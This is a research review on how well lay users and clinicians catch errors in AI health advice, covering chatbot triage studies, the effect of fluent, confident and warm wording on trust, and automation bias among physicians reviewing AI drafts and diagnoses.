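Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those decisions, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider. Participants then played the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of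 the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Everyone had to choose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name all the conditions they thought relevant.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. This makes it possible to see where the right answer disappeared:

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
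|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Most people in every group chose wrongly, usually by underestimating the urgency. The models alone were also worse at this than at naming conditions, choosing the right level only 56.3% of the time on average even when given the full scenario.

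#### Leaving out symptoms

The drop between the first two rows of the table is mostly due to poor communication. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person whose scenario described gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. That person might have examined the reply carefully and found nothing wrong, because it could have been a sensible response to what they had typed.

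The user is only partly at fault. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the same result to the models' training. It argues that the models had enough knowledge to ask for the missing details but had not been given the goal of asking. In its view, training teaches a model to continue the text it is given rather than to identify what is missing. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

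Two people using GPT-4o were given a scenario about bleeding around the brain, and both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar, but a sudden onset is an important warning sign of this kind of bleeding, and GPT-4o should have asked the second person about it. That person couldn't see the other reply, so to recognize the bad advice they would have needed to know already that a severe headache with a stiff neck can be an emergency.

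#### Choosing among the suggestions

The drop between the last two rows has more to do with judgement. In about half the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one. Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions most often, yet its users named the fewest on average.

Bean and colleagues counted a suggested condition as correct if it appeared on the doctors' list. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct. If users had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% would have been correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the correct ones.

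The measures from the previous section make this easier to compare with other studies. Suppose that everything users named came from the chatbot. In 100 conversations, the figures would work out roughly like this:

| | Correct suggestions | Incorrect suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned by the model | 75 | 146 |
| Kept by the user | 51 | 82 |
| Dropped by the user | 24 (32%) | 64 (44%) |

Users would then have a hit rate of 44%, a false-alarm rate of 32% and a d′ of about 0.3. The people who judged Denecke and Gabarron's 15 short conversations had a d′ of about 1.3.

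The comparison is rough because some users must have named conditions they thought of themselves. The researchers had also asked for every relevant condition, so users were allowed to keep doubtful ones, and a doctor who lists possible diagnoses expects most of them to be wrong. But users dropped about 40% of the conditions the models suggested. By this estimate, 27% of the dropped conditions were correct, compared with 38% of those they kept.

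People not only missed errors but also rejected correct suggestions. More suspicion would make this second problem, called underreliance, worse.

#### Users who put the model right

Some users steered a conversation away from a mistake. In one case, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms of renal colic, the pain that kidney stones cause, and the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another user seems to have deliberately held back some symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them later, which is a clever test but a risky one if the missing symptom is the one that matters. Two others appear to have trusted the model because it seemed human or sure of itself, which is a poor guide to whether it is right. Bean and colleagues don't say how often users corrected a model's mistake, so these cases show only that it is possible.

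Participants also had some idea of how well they were doing, since they were more confident in their choice of care when it was correct. But people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care.

#### Would newer models help?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. A current chatbot would probably do better with the full scenarios, and if it asked more questions, fewer users would leave out something important. It is less clear that users would make better use of its advice. In the NOHARM study, doctors using the much newer GPT-5.4 also left many of its sound suggestions out of their plans, despite having the training to judge them.

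Developers can't find out how well people use AI health advice by having an AI system play the patient. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with GPT-4o, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than people did.

### Advice that fits what people expect

Readers without medical knowledge can still compare health advice with what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how much this matters with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which someone asked for health advice, and the researchers told them the advice came from a human nurse, a specialized "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

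Two of the conversations had an intuitive and a counterintuitive version. Someone trying to lower their cholesterol was told either to cut down on saturated fat or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates. Someone with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care at once or that the details made a heart attack unlikely and they should treat it as acid reflux. The researchers considered all of this advice accurate.

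Participants rated the intuitive advice 3.46 out of 5 for credibility and the counterintuitive advice 3.12. This difference was similar to the one between the human nurse (3.53) and the two AI sources (3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT). Participants were also less inclined to say the patient should follow the counterintuitive advice. That advice was also accurate, so rating it lower was closer to a false alarm than to detecting an error.

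The credibility gap was 0.20 points for the cholesterol advice and 0.48 for the chest discomfort advice. Landrum and colleagues conclude that people penalize surprising advice more when the stakes are high. However, the surprising advice about chest discomfort was also the less urgent advice, so participants may simply have preferred to be careful. That is reasonable for someone who can't rule out a heart attack, because the usual result of being too careful is an unnecessary trip to hospital.

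None of the advice was wrong in this experiment, so the experiment can't show how well people catch errors. Landrum makes the same point in an interview with Dolan (2026), *People trust human nurses more than AI*. But if people judge advice by how well it fits their expectations, they should be worst at catching errors that confirm what they already think. The man who ate sodium bromide may be an example, because he had already decided to cut out chloride and was looking for a substitute.

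### Which errors people catch

Denecke and Gabarron's results are more useful here when broken down by answer. Their 115 participants judged five answers that the researchers considered inaccurate:

| Wrong answer about | Called it inaccurate | Neutral | Called it accurate | Would follow it (average, 1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% | 2.44 |
| A child with a high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% | 2.54 |
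| A rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| A headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% | 3.71 |

More people called each of these answers inaccurate than accurate. Average willingness to follow each one was below the middle of the scale, while for each of the ten accurate answers it was above the middle, between 4.30 and 5.94. The claim that lay users cannot detect errors is therefore too strong, though it is worrying that a third of participants accepted a wrong answer about a headache.

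Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people find false reassurance easier to spot about conditions widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain or a child's fever, than about more ambiguous ones, such as a rash or heartburn. Their own figures don't fit this well, since participants caught the heartburn error most often and the chest pain error was one of the two they caught least.

The content of the answers offers a better explanation. The heartburn answer told the user to "just ignore it" and claimed that heartburn is never dangerous, an absolute claim that a reader can doubt without medical training. The headache answer blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and more water. These are common causes, and the advice is sensible for many headaches, so a reader can reject it only by knowing what else a headache with visual disturbance might mean. However, the headache and chest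 pain answers were also the two with tentative wording, and five wrong answers are too few to separate the effect of wording from that of content.

Other errors also contradict something an ordinary person knows. In one of Bean and colleagues' conversations, the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Anyone living in the UK could see that this was wrong. An ordinary person could also notice when an answer contradicts itself, as ChatGPT Health's did in the respiratory failure case.

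Missing information is harder to notice, but people may sometimes notice when a chatbot hasn't asked a question it should have. Some of Denecke and Gabarron's participants commented that the chatbot should have asked for more details before giving advice. It is unclear how many people said this, because the researchers had two language models summarize the comments and did not check the summaries against human coding. It is easier to notice that a chatbot hasn't asked how long a fever has lasted than that it has left out a warning sign the reader has never heard of.

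People can also protect themselves from an error they don't detect by seeking a second opinion. Only 41.7% of participants called the chest pain answer inaccurate, but 87.8% said they would seek a second opinion after reading it. The same share called the headache answer inaccurate, and 73.9% said they would seek a second opinion. These were intentions in imaginary situations, and seeking a second opinion takes more effort than saying you would. Still, measuring only how many people detect an error may overstate the risk to lay users.

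### Does knowing more help?

The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that people are particularly likely to miss inaccurate chatbot answers if they have lower health literacy, meaning less ability to find, understand and use health information, or if they rely more on chatbots.

Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between trust in the chatbot's advice and health literacy, age, or previous use of chatbots for medical advice. This is weaker evidence against the review than it seems. They measured health literacy by asking people how confident they were in understanding health information, and 109 of the 115 said they were at least somewhat confident, so only six participants represented people who struggle to understand it.

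Another limitation is that the analysis tested only whether people with higher health literacy trusted the chatbot's answers more or less overall. To find out whether they were better at detecting errors, the researchers would have had to test whether these people showed a larger gap between their trust in right answers and their trust in wrong ones. A knowledgeable reader might trust right answers more and wrong answers less, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

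People who feel knowledgeable about their health may even be less critical of AI advice. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do." Those who agreed more tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18), it did not appear for ChatGPT, and this part of the study was exploratory. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that people who are confident in their own judgement will be more critical of AI advice.

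Experience with AI could help too, if it taught people where chatbots go wrong. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, looked at people who habitually rely on AI. They ran one experiment with 338 students and another with 563 online workers. Participants saw a patient's hospital discharge instructions next to a version written by GPT-4o. That version was either faithful to the original or had critical medical details changed in three places (six in the second experiment). Participants didn't need medical knowledge to catch these errors, since the correct text was on the same screen.

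On average, people trusted the faithful versions more, but in the second experiment the difference was only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for someone with average reliance on AI. The difference shrank as reliance increased, and according to the researchers' model it would disappear for someone less than half a point above average on the five-point reliance scale. Putting key passages in bold made no significant difference.

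The way Ahmed and colleagues measured trust makes the size of this effect uncertain. Two of the four items in the second experiment, including "I trust AI tools", were about AI in general, so people who rely on AI would probably agree with them whatever the text contained. In the first experiment, answers to the trust and reliance questions overlapped so much that the two scales may have measured nearly the same thing. The researchers also measured people's reliance on AI instead of assigning it, so they can't tell whether habitual use makes people read less carefully or less careful readers are more likely to become habitual users.

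## How fluent and friendly wording affects judgement

The wording of a health answer affects how much people trust it. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. In experiments so far, fluent wording has mostly raised trust in right and wrong answers alike. There is little evidence that it makes readers worse at telling them apart, although most weren't good at that to begin with.

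### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

The best-known experiment on fluency and judgement varied the colour of the text rather than its wording. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in colours that stood out against the white screen, such as blue and red, and others in fainter colours, such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clear ones more often. According to a later summary in *Processing of veracity cues*, this happened whether or not the clear statements were true.

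The colour effect was small, with a standardized difference (Cohen's d, which is not the same as d′) of about 0.13, so the average clear statement would seem truer than about 55% of the faint ones. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, with a difference of 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. The colour effect may also be unreliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no effect in two online experiments, although people read the high-contrast statements faster.

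One explanation is that people mistake a statement that is easy to read for one they have heard before, and familiar statements are often true. For example, the question of where Osorno is has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the right answer is probably the one people have heard most.

Readers can sensibly judge a human author partly by the writing. A leaflet full of garbled sentences probably had no editor, and someone who didn't proofread it may not have checked the doses either. A clear, detailed page about a drug usually comes from someone who had to learn about the drug before writing it. These inferences don't hold for a language model, because it learned to write from its training text as a whole and can write just as clearly about a drug it knows little about.

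People can unlearn the habit of believing what is easy to read, at least in a laboratory. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants judged whether easy statements were true and got immediate feedback. All the true statements were in faint colours and all the false ones in clear colours. Afterwards, they were more likely to believe new statements in faint colours. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback. Someone whose chatbot wrongly calls a rash harmless may never discover the mistake if the rash goes away by itself.

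### Four properties of a persuasive answer

"Fluent" often refers to four different properties: readability, length and detail, confident tone, and warmth. For example, a chatbot might tell someone with a headache and disturbed vision, "It's probably eye strain, so get some rest." This reply is easy to read, but short and tentative. Adding three sentences about how screens tire the eyes would make it longer, replacing "probably" with "definitely" would make it more confident, and adding "that sounds miserable" would make it warmer. If the person needs urgent care, the advice is equally bad in every version.

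#### Plain words

Medical texts in plain language persuade people more than texts full of technical terms. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which lay people read arguments for medical claims. One version of each text used many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Readers of the plain version agreed more with the claim, felt more confident in their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. The last result is the most worrying for health advice, because people might seek fewer second opinions.

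Researchers have found the same "easiness effect" with real journalism and even with sources that were obviously not credible. But many of these experiments used invented claims so participants couldn't already know the answer. Those experiments show that plain wording makes people more willing to believe a claim, but not whether it makes them worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Scharrer and colleagues ran an experiment with 43 students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. They gave the students texts that supported or contradicted that belief, and plain wording made a text more persuasive only when it supported the belief. This fits Landrum and colleagues' finding that people give more credit to advice they expect, but an experiment with 43 students reading about climate change is weak evidence about health.

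#### Length and detail

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer without helping them judge it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, then had the models explain the same answers at different lengths. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a phrase indicating the model's confidence level.

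In this experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. No one saw a question more than once, but across the group each question appeared in every style about equally often. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still in answers with long ones.

Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as how often a person gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no explanation (equivalent to a d′ of roughly 0.14 and 0.25). The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on discrimination as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

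This is evidence against the idea that longer replies help readers notice contradictions. The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to use the extra detail. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The details in an answer can also be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbot could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated it as more informative. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much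 less effective at promoting conspiracies. Health chatbots aren't normally instructed to mislead people, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a well-argued answer can persuade people even when its evidence is false.

#### Confident tone

Steyvers and colleagues varied tone in the same experiment. Explanations began with some form of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and the researchers paired these phrases with answers regardless of how likely the answers were to be right. For all three models, people's confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty.

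That would be useful if a chatbot's tone normally reflected how likely it was to be right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, it reflected this poorly. A model calculates probabilities as it writes, and Steyvers and colleagues compared how well these separated right answers from wrong ones with how well 122 readers did:

| AUC | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
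| The model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People reading its explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The models had information about their own reliability that their wording did not convey. The researchers' university calls this a "discrimination gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). Deliberate statements of uncertainty could close part of the gap.

A confident tone doesn't always make errors harder to notice. Of Denecke and Gabarron's five wrong health answers, people caught the two with tentative wording least often, although differences in content may explain this. Confident wording may make an error harder to notice for readers who know nothing about the subject but easier for those who know a little, because a flat claim is easier to contradict than a tentative one.

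#### Warmth

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, reports the most relevant health experiment on friendly wording. Its 477 adult participants were told they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. Some of it was absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

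Participants saw the same false claims from either a highly conversational version of the assistant or a plainer one. According to the Russian news site Век (*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, 2026), the conversational version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing.

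People trusted the conversational version more, though according to Век they did not find it more accurate or objective. They were less inclined to see it as a typical machine, mechanical and incapable of human judgement, and this went with greater trust. The experiment is weaker evidence for this explanation than for the effect of style, because Liao and Sundar assigned the style at random but could not assign people's beliefs about machines. Something else may have affected both those beliefs and trust. The conversational version also combined several features, any of which could have made the difference. For example, a chatbot that remembers what someone said earlier may seem competent as well as friendly.

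Liao and Sundar also tested whether giving people a way to verify the information would counteract the friendly style. Seeing a sign that verification was possible did not reduce trust. People who used a verification button found the information less credible, but only half of those who had the choice (61 of 122) clicked it. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious. Another group had to click before continuing, which helps separate the effect of checking from that of prior suspicion.

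### How well good writing tracks good medicine

The more often well-written answers are also correct, the more safely readers can rely on wording. Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CLExEval* with 40 rare medical cases. They prepared five versions of each case, each with fewer clues to the diagnosis than the last, and gave them to GPT-4o-mini and to HuatuoGPT, a model trained for medicine. Two physicians and two senior medical interns then scored the replies on seven scales, including communication and diagnostic precision.

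GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95% of the full cases correctly, but only 32.5% of the versions with the fewest clues. Its writing remained almost as good on those versions, scoring 0.88 out of 1 for communication, while its diagnostic precision was 0.45. HuatuoGPT wrote less well but was safer in one respect. When it missed the diagnosis, its justification often became visibly thin or irrelevant, which gave the reader some warning, whereas GPT-4o-mini still gave plausible reasons for the wrong disease.

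The correlation between communication and diagnostic precision was 0.48. If both qualities roughly follow a bell curve, the better written of two randomly chosen replies would also be more accurate about two times in three. A reader with two conflicting answers and no other information could therefore treat the quality of the writing as weak evidence of which is more accurate.

A reader with only one answer learns much less. The correlation doesn't show how likely a well-written answer is to be right, because that also depends on how hard the case is and how much the model knows about it. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's replies to the full cases were well written and correct, but most of its replies to the cases with the fewest clues were well written and wrong. Someone who typed in three symptoms and forgot the fourth would get an equally well-written answer and have no way of knowing whether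 it was right.

Even 0.48 may be too high for lay readers. The same people scored communication and diagnosis, and a rater who knows that the diagnosis is right may find the explanation clearer. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) found that people who evaluated chatbot answers often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. These evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, although the scoring forms also changed between rounds. Lay readers may also have a different idea of good writing. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the answers that lay readers found easiest to understand came from the model that physicians rated least complete.

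Ajmal M. and colleagues also asked four language models to grade 142 replies that the human experts had scored very low. GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT passed every one for which it gave a valid grade, even though the researchers had given the models the correct diagnosis. The researchers attribute this partly to the replies' fluent writing. But the set contained no good replies, so the test can't show whether fluency misled the models or whether they would have passed almost anything.

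#### Patients and physicians on diabetes advice

*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares what patients and physicians think of AI advice on type 2 diabetes. The 21 patients surveyed, all in northern China, had used AI for questions about their condition. On scales up to 10, they rated it 9.05 for convenience and 8.14 for general satisfaction.

The patients also supplied 784 questions that they remembered asking. The researchers and seven physicians chose 66 of these, and the physicians scored answers from ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and ERNIE Bot out of 120. Answers to factual questions, such as whether diabetes can be cured, averaged 99, while answers about how to use medication averaged 88. DeepSeek's accuracy score fell from about 27 out of 30 on factual questions to about 20 on medication questions.

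Many of the physicians' complaints were about omissions. One physician described an answer about ketogenic diets that listed the pros and cons but did not clearly warn people with kidney disease against them. A balanced tone can make such an answer seem careful. ERNIE Bot scored highest of the four for practical instructions, but it sometimes left out safety conditions, such as warnings for patients with damaged eyes or nerves. Patients with these complications can easily follow numbered steps without learning that the steps don't apply to them.

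Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for how polished language can suggest more authority than the content deserves. This interpretation is plausible, but the study did not measure the effect. Patients rated their use of AI in general, while physicians rated particular answers, and the researchers did not vary the wording. Patients may have been satisfied because AI was quick and always available. They also had reservations. They gave AI only 5.62 for personalization, and one said that if AI and the doctor disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor."

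### More trust or worse discrimination?

Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on length comes closest to showing how fluency affects error detection. It suggests that longer responses make people more willing to believe an answer but no worse at telling whether it is right. However, participants could barely do this even with the shortest responses (AUC 0.57, where 0.5 is chance), so their judgement had little room to get worse. A long, polished explanation might have more effect on a nurse or an experienced patient, who can usually tell a bad answer from a good one.

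Liao and Sundar's experiment can't show how well people tell correct advice from false advice, because every participant received false information. If the friendly assistant had also given some correct advice, people might have trusted that more too, which would have been an improvement. A verification button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them pick out the errors.

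Two other experiments on tone, neither about health, had mixed results. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a warm style indirectly increased agreement with the chatbot when it was wrong. But students in Pak and colleagues' quiz were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the chatbot was polite.

### Why harder text is a poor remedy

If easy reading makes people less critical, harder reading might make them more careful, and there is some evidence that it does. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although they know that it was Noah. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that people made this mistake less often when the question was harder to process. *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to replicate this finding. But people can catch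 this error because they already know the story. Harder wording won't give readers medical knowledge they lack, such as that a headache with disturbed vision can be an emergency.

Harder text would also make people doubt correct advice. Suppose that readers of plainly written answers reject 17% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, and that harder wording raises these rates to 30% and 20%. Readers would be about equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones in both cases, with a d′ of roughly 0.3. If 200 of 1,000 answers were wrong, harder wording would make readers reject 26 more wrong answers and 80 more right ones, some of which might be advice to go to hospital.

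This calculation holds only if people can still understand the harder version, and many would not. Of the 21 patients in the diabetes study, five had no formal education and two had only been to primary school. The physicians in that study praised answers that used simple comparisons, such as describing insulin and its receptor as a key and a lock. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* describes how easy texts can make people overconfident, but it also calls simplification an effective way to make science easier to understand.

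It would be better to keep the text plain and tell readers what they can't judge from it. In the research that Scharrer and colleagues review, plain texts affected people's judgement less when a warning explained that the topic was complex, or when people learned that the claim was disputed, though neither removed the effect completely. A health chatbot could give such a warning in one short sentence, but the warning would need testing on right answers as well as wrong ones.

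## Reviewing AI drafts and diagnoses as a clinician

Clinicians know far more than lay users about what a safe answer contains, but in experiments they still fail to catch many unsafe ones. In one simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, and each of four serious errors was missed by at least 13 of them. It is less clear how many of these misses the AI caused, because few experiments show how the same doctors would have done without it.

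### What a reviewer does

Many US clinics have a patient portal, a website or app where patients message their care team. Some clinics use an AI tool that drafts a reply from the patient's message and often part of the medical record. In the version built into Epic's record system, the clinician chooses between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply", and can edit the draft or send it as it is. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

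A suggested diagnosis reaches the patient less directly, because the doctor reads it, perhaps alongside a textbook, before deciding what the patient has and which tests to order. If the doctor adopts a wrong suggestion, the patient hears it as the doctor's own opinion.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician in both arrangements as the "final filter". It also warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers.

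### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. A doctor with this bias might read a draft that attributes a child's vomiting to a stomach bug and send it without considering other causes. AHRQ notes that the bias is stronger under time pressure and heavy workloads, which are also the main reasons for using a drafting tool.

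Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer you see. It can affect even a doctor who works hard on the draft. They might correct the advice on fluids, soften the tone and add a line about school without questioning whether the child has a stomach bug. AHRQ also lists confirmation bias, which here means checking an answer less thoroughly because it matches what you already suspected. These tendencies are hard to tell apart in an experiment because they all end with the doctor sending the same wrong message.

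Omissions are hard for any reader to notice, and an AI draft can make them harder because the doctor has to think of what is missing while reading a text that looks finished. A doctor writing from scratch has to keep deciding what to say next, and may think of the missing item in the process.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote in about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply suggesting that the drug might require changes to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The suggestion about diet may have been true, so a doctor who checked only for false statements could have approved it.

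### Four flawed drafts

Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

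| Error in the draft | Kind of failure | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | False statement | The patient's medication list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | False statement | Current vaccination guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Undertriage | The patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Undertriage | The patient's message |

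Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to adequately address each error, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Only five flagged the ketoacidosis, although the child had textbook signs of it. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected them all.

Depending on the error, 35–45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the flawed draft unedited. For each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. A health system that counts edits to check whether clinicians are reviewing drafts would count those edited drafts as successful reviews.

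The results give little support to the idea that omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis and the average was two-thirds, then an average of about 13 must have missed each of the other errors, including the misspelled medicine. But Biro and colleagues measured whether physicians corrected the errors, not whether they noticed them. A busy doctor might see a typo and leave it, thinking the patient will understand. A doctor who recognized ketoacidosis in a child would be very unlikely to leave the draft unchanged. The physicians may therefore have noticed more of the false statements than they corrected.

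Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use, even though more than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error. Some may have meant that the drafts were safe once a doctor had edited them, but the physicians' own edits left most of the errors in place.

The experiment had no group of physicians replying without AI, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. Doctors who write their own messages can overlook urgent symptoms too. If 10 of 20 doctors would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided, the draft would account for only five of the 15 misses. Biro and colleagues suggest explanations including automation bias, burnout, and attention that lapsed because most drafts were sound, but they did not test these separately, and burnout could cause misses with or without AI.

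This gap matters less for deciding whether clinician review is a safeguard, because most of the errors got past the reviewers, whatever the cause. However, the test was small, with 20 physicians and four errors, and the patients were fictitious.

### How drafts change what doctors write

An earlier study by Shan Chen and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, did compare edited drafts with doctors' own replies. GPT-4 drafted answers to questions from 100 simulated cancer patients, and six radiation oncologists took part. According to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits, while 7.7% posed a safety risk if sent unedited. GPT-4 usually got the medical facts right, and its mistakes came from misjudging the clinical situation, particularly how urgent it was.

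The replies that doctors wrote themselves differed significantly in content from both GPT-4's drafts and the replies doctors produced by editing those drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* notes that GPT-4 offered more education and less direct action. The difference between the edited replies and the doctors' own is evidence of anchoring, but not necessarily of harm, since some patients would benefit from a fuller explanation. It would be harmful if a doctor who would otherwise have told a patient to come in that day sent an explanation of side effects instead.

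Doctors who examine the patient themselves may be less susceptible. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. The researchers compared notes from physicians who had PreA's help with notes from physicians who did not. The notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans, and a computer classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. This suggests that the physicians were not simply copying the AI's assessments. The trial doesn't show how well they would have caught an error, because the researchers did not plant any.

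### Wrong diagnoses after AI training

Health systems often propose training as a remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

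Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o along with the usual resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls these errors "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that a language model makes up. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

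| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the share of correct first choices on the flawed cases must have been about 62%, or 54% using the adjusted gap. The errors substantially reduced accuracy, but the physicians still got more than half of those cases right. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, so some of the physicians who got the flawed cases right may never have seen the errors.

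The comparison may also overstate automation bias, because the control group had correct advice, which probably helped them. If, for example, physicians with no AI would have chosen the right diagnosis in 75% of the flawed cases, then wrong advice would have lowered the other group's accuracy by 13 points (from 75% to 62%). The rest of the gap would be due to the control group's correct advice.

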